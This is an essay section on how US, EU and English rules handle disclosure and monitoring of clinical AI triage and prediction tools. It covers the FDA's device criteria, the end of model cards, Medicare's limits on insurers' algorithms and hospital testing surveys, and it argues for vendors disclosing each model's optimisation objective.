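Human review changed far more decisions in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay that draws on records released after a lawsuit, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and approvals rose to 84% after clinical review. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. These figures come from AI in real use, but they don't show whether the clinicians were right about the other 16. A reviewer can open and study a refused request as a separate case,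 whereas a triage nurse sees dozens of urgency levels in a shift, and nothing marks a low one as a refusal.

### What the FDA regulates

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, support a professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's non-binding guidance, last revised on January 29, 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

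Whether software counts as a medical device often depends on urgency. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the tool instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device. Sepsis alarms are devices, as is software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. A tool that sets urgency levels in an emergency department would probably be one too, because the nurse has little time to check its reasoning.

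A 30-day readmission score that a case manager reads at discharge is harder to classify because it resembles two tools that the guidance treats differently. One is software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily heart rate and similar readings, which the guidance lists as a device. The other is a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, which the guidance does not call for regulating if doctors use it for planning.

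The Cures Act also excludes administrative software from FDA review, including programs that analyse past insurance claims to predict future use of care. The exclusion could cover a model like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although hospitals used its cost predictions to allocate nursing.

The FDA recommends that vendors who want to keep their software outside the device rules describe its general method, data and validation results in plain language. A good description would name the outcome used for validation, from which a careful reader could infer the label. The guidance doesn't separately cover the reward or the reasons behind an alarm threshold. Device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but when a patient deteriorates in a waiting room, it can look like an ordinary bad outcome, and the software's role may go unnoticed.

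### The end of federal model cards

The federal rule that came closest to making developers disclose a prediction model's objective ends on December 28, 2026. It is part of the certification programme for electronic record software run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the developer, funding source, output, suitable and unsuitable uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. The card also covers validation, performance and monitoring plans.

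A model card that described the output as "risk of readmission within 30 days" would show that the model predicts a proxy. The hospital would still have to ask whether the label included observation stays or patients who died at home.

ONC originally proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule, HTI-5, removes only 14 but still abolishes the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's effective date as December 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1.

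Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC is probably right about clinicians, but some commenters on the proposal pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who buy, approve and monitor software.

The nondiscrimination rule is a poor substitute here. It bans discrimination through decision-support tools and requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age as inputs. A search for tools that use race would have missed the cost-prediction model, which excluded race but was biased because of its label.

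### Medicare's limits on insurers' algorithms

Medicare regulates some decisions directly, whatever software is used to make them. Under a CMS rule in force since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS explained in guidance that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need nursing-home care, but can't end coverage based on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first.

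This deals with the most obvious misuse of a prediction. But the insurer doesn't have to disclose what the algorithm was optimised for, and it can still use a prediction to help schedule the reassessments, as naviHealth does with nH Predict.

A payer can find problems by checking its vendors, as CMS did in its WISeR pilot. In the first three months, CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. CMS pays these vendors partly from the savings on denied care, so their incentives are as relevant as their accuracy. The public learned of the demands only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

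### Voluntary guidance for US hospitals

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. It covers governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety incidents, bias and staff training.

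Unlike most federal rules, the guidance asks hospitals to keep monitoring tools after introducing them. None of its seven headings covers what a tool is designed to optimize, although a committee could reasonably raise that question under governance or bias. Model cards are about to disappear, so a hospital that wants this information will need to require it in the contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 items at purchase and again with every update. For a tool that affects triage, a hospital should also ask for the exact definition of the label or reward, how it treats deaths and observation stays, and what the vendor was trying to improve when it chose the default threshold.

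### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The duties for systems on that list were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes their aim as simplifying the Act and reducing its burden. A triage tool that is also a medical device already has to meet the EU's separate device rules, which require manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

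Once the high-risk duties apply, a vendor must state in its technical file "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is the most direct disclosure requirement in the rules described here, but the file is for regulators. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which cover matters such as the tool's purpose, accuracy and known risks. A vendor could also truthfully write "accurate prediction of readmission" in the file without explaining that a death at home is labelled a success.

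The Act also requires vendors to monitor systems after sale and hospitals to monitor them in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to override it and must understand automation bias, but these requirements do not guarantee them enough time for oversight. Triage systems already on sale in December 2027 will generally be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so hospitals could keep using older tools without the new disclosures for years. The Act's triage entry also covers only emergencies, so a model used to choose which patients to phone after discharge would be high-risk only if it qualified on some other ground.

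### NHS and medicines-regulator rules in England

In England, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect data on how their devices perform in use and to report serious incidents.

The NHS adds two safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, and an up-to-date log of possible hazards. DCB0160 is useful because it covers how a particular hospital uses the software, including its local settings. A safety officer could list "staff use this score to meet the four-hour target" as a hazard and say how the hospital will control it. Neither standard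 specifically requires anyone to ask what the tool was optimised for, so that check depends on the officer thinking of it.

The table compares these rules on disclosure and monitoring.

| Rule | Disclosure of the objective | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules and guidance | Indirect, through recommended descriptions of method and validation | Reports of serious harm, for devices only |
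| US model cards, until December 28, 2026 | Partial, through output, purpose and funding | Developer describes its plans |
| Medicare Advantage rules | None | No specific duty to monitor the algorithm |
| Joint Commission guidance (voluntary) | Not specifically | Hospital monitors |
| EU AI Act, from December 2, 2027 | Explicit, in a file for regulators | Vendor and hospital monitor |
| MHRA rules and NHS standards | Not specifically | Manufacturer monitors, and both keep hazard logs |

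### How many hospitals test their models

Chang and colleagues analysed a 2024 survey of US hospitals with a 51% response rate. They found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records. The table shows how many of those hospitals tested or monitored their models.

| | All or most models | Some or a few | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
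| Tested for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitored after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. Most of those that didn't report testing answered "don't know", even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically the chief information officer.

According to Healthcare Dive, a *Health Affairs* study of the 2023 survey found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Chang and colleagues report higher figures for the same year, 80% and 73%, but these include hospitals that tested only a few models. Their figures for hospitals that tested all or most models are 63% and 44%, so the two analyses probably differ mainly in what they count as testing.

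Hospitals that build their own models are more likely to test them locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. They have the necessary experts, whereas a hospital that relies on its records vendor may not. The *Health Affairs* researchers also found less testing of administrative tools such as billing automation, and suggest that hospitals may wrongly see these as low-risk. Billing software that changes recorded diagnoses can also change a hospital's readmission score. Billing was the fastest-growing use in Chang and colleagues' data, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals with predictive AI in one year.

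Even the higher figures provide little evidence about whether models have bad objectives, because a readmission model can pass all these checks even if the label it is tested against leaves out deaths.

### Whether stricter duties would help

The main argument for stricter duties is that a vendor knows what it trained its model to do, while a hospital can find out only by asking. In a letter about the proposal to abolish model cards, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, and Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed their removal. Without a common rule, each hospital has to negotiate for the same information. A system with 40 hospitals can insist on it, but a rural hospital will probably sign the standard contract without it.

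Opponents argue that such duties delay useful tools. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts complaints that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support went beyond the law and inhibited innovation. When the FDA replaced that guidance in January 2026, its commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). Delay can do harm. If the deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas caused even part of the fall in deaths there, an extra year of paperwork would have led to more deaths.

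The US Department of Health and Human Services estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, including the 14 criteria it removes. The saving from abolishing model cards alone must be smaller, so the estimate is weak evidence against a much shorter disclosure that gave only the label, the reward and the reason for the default threshold.

The burden on hospitals is a stronger objection to compulsory local testing. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems, and an expensive testing requirement could widen that gap. Small hospitals also have too few patients for a useful test. A hospital with 20 emergency visits a day sees about 7,300 patients a year, of whom 73 would be critically ill at the 1% rate assumed in the monitoring plan. The trial in that plan needed about 546 critically ill patients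 in each arm, so this hospital would need about 15 years to see enough of them for both arms.

Giving every hospital the same duty would therefore be a mistake. Vendors could disclose a tool's objective once for all their customers, at little cost, and large hospital groups could test tools on their own patients and publish the results. Small hospitals could contribute their records to a shared evaluation, but they would still need to check their own thresholds and staff targets, because no outside evaluation can do that.
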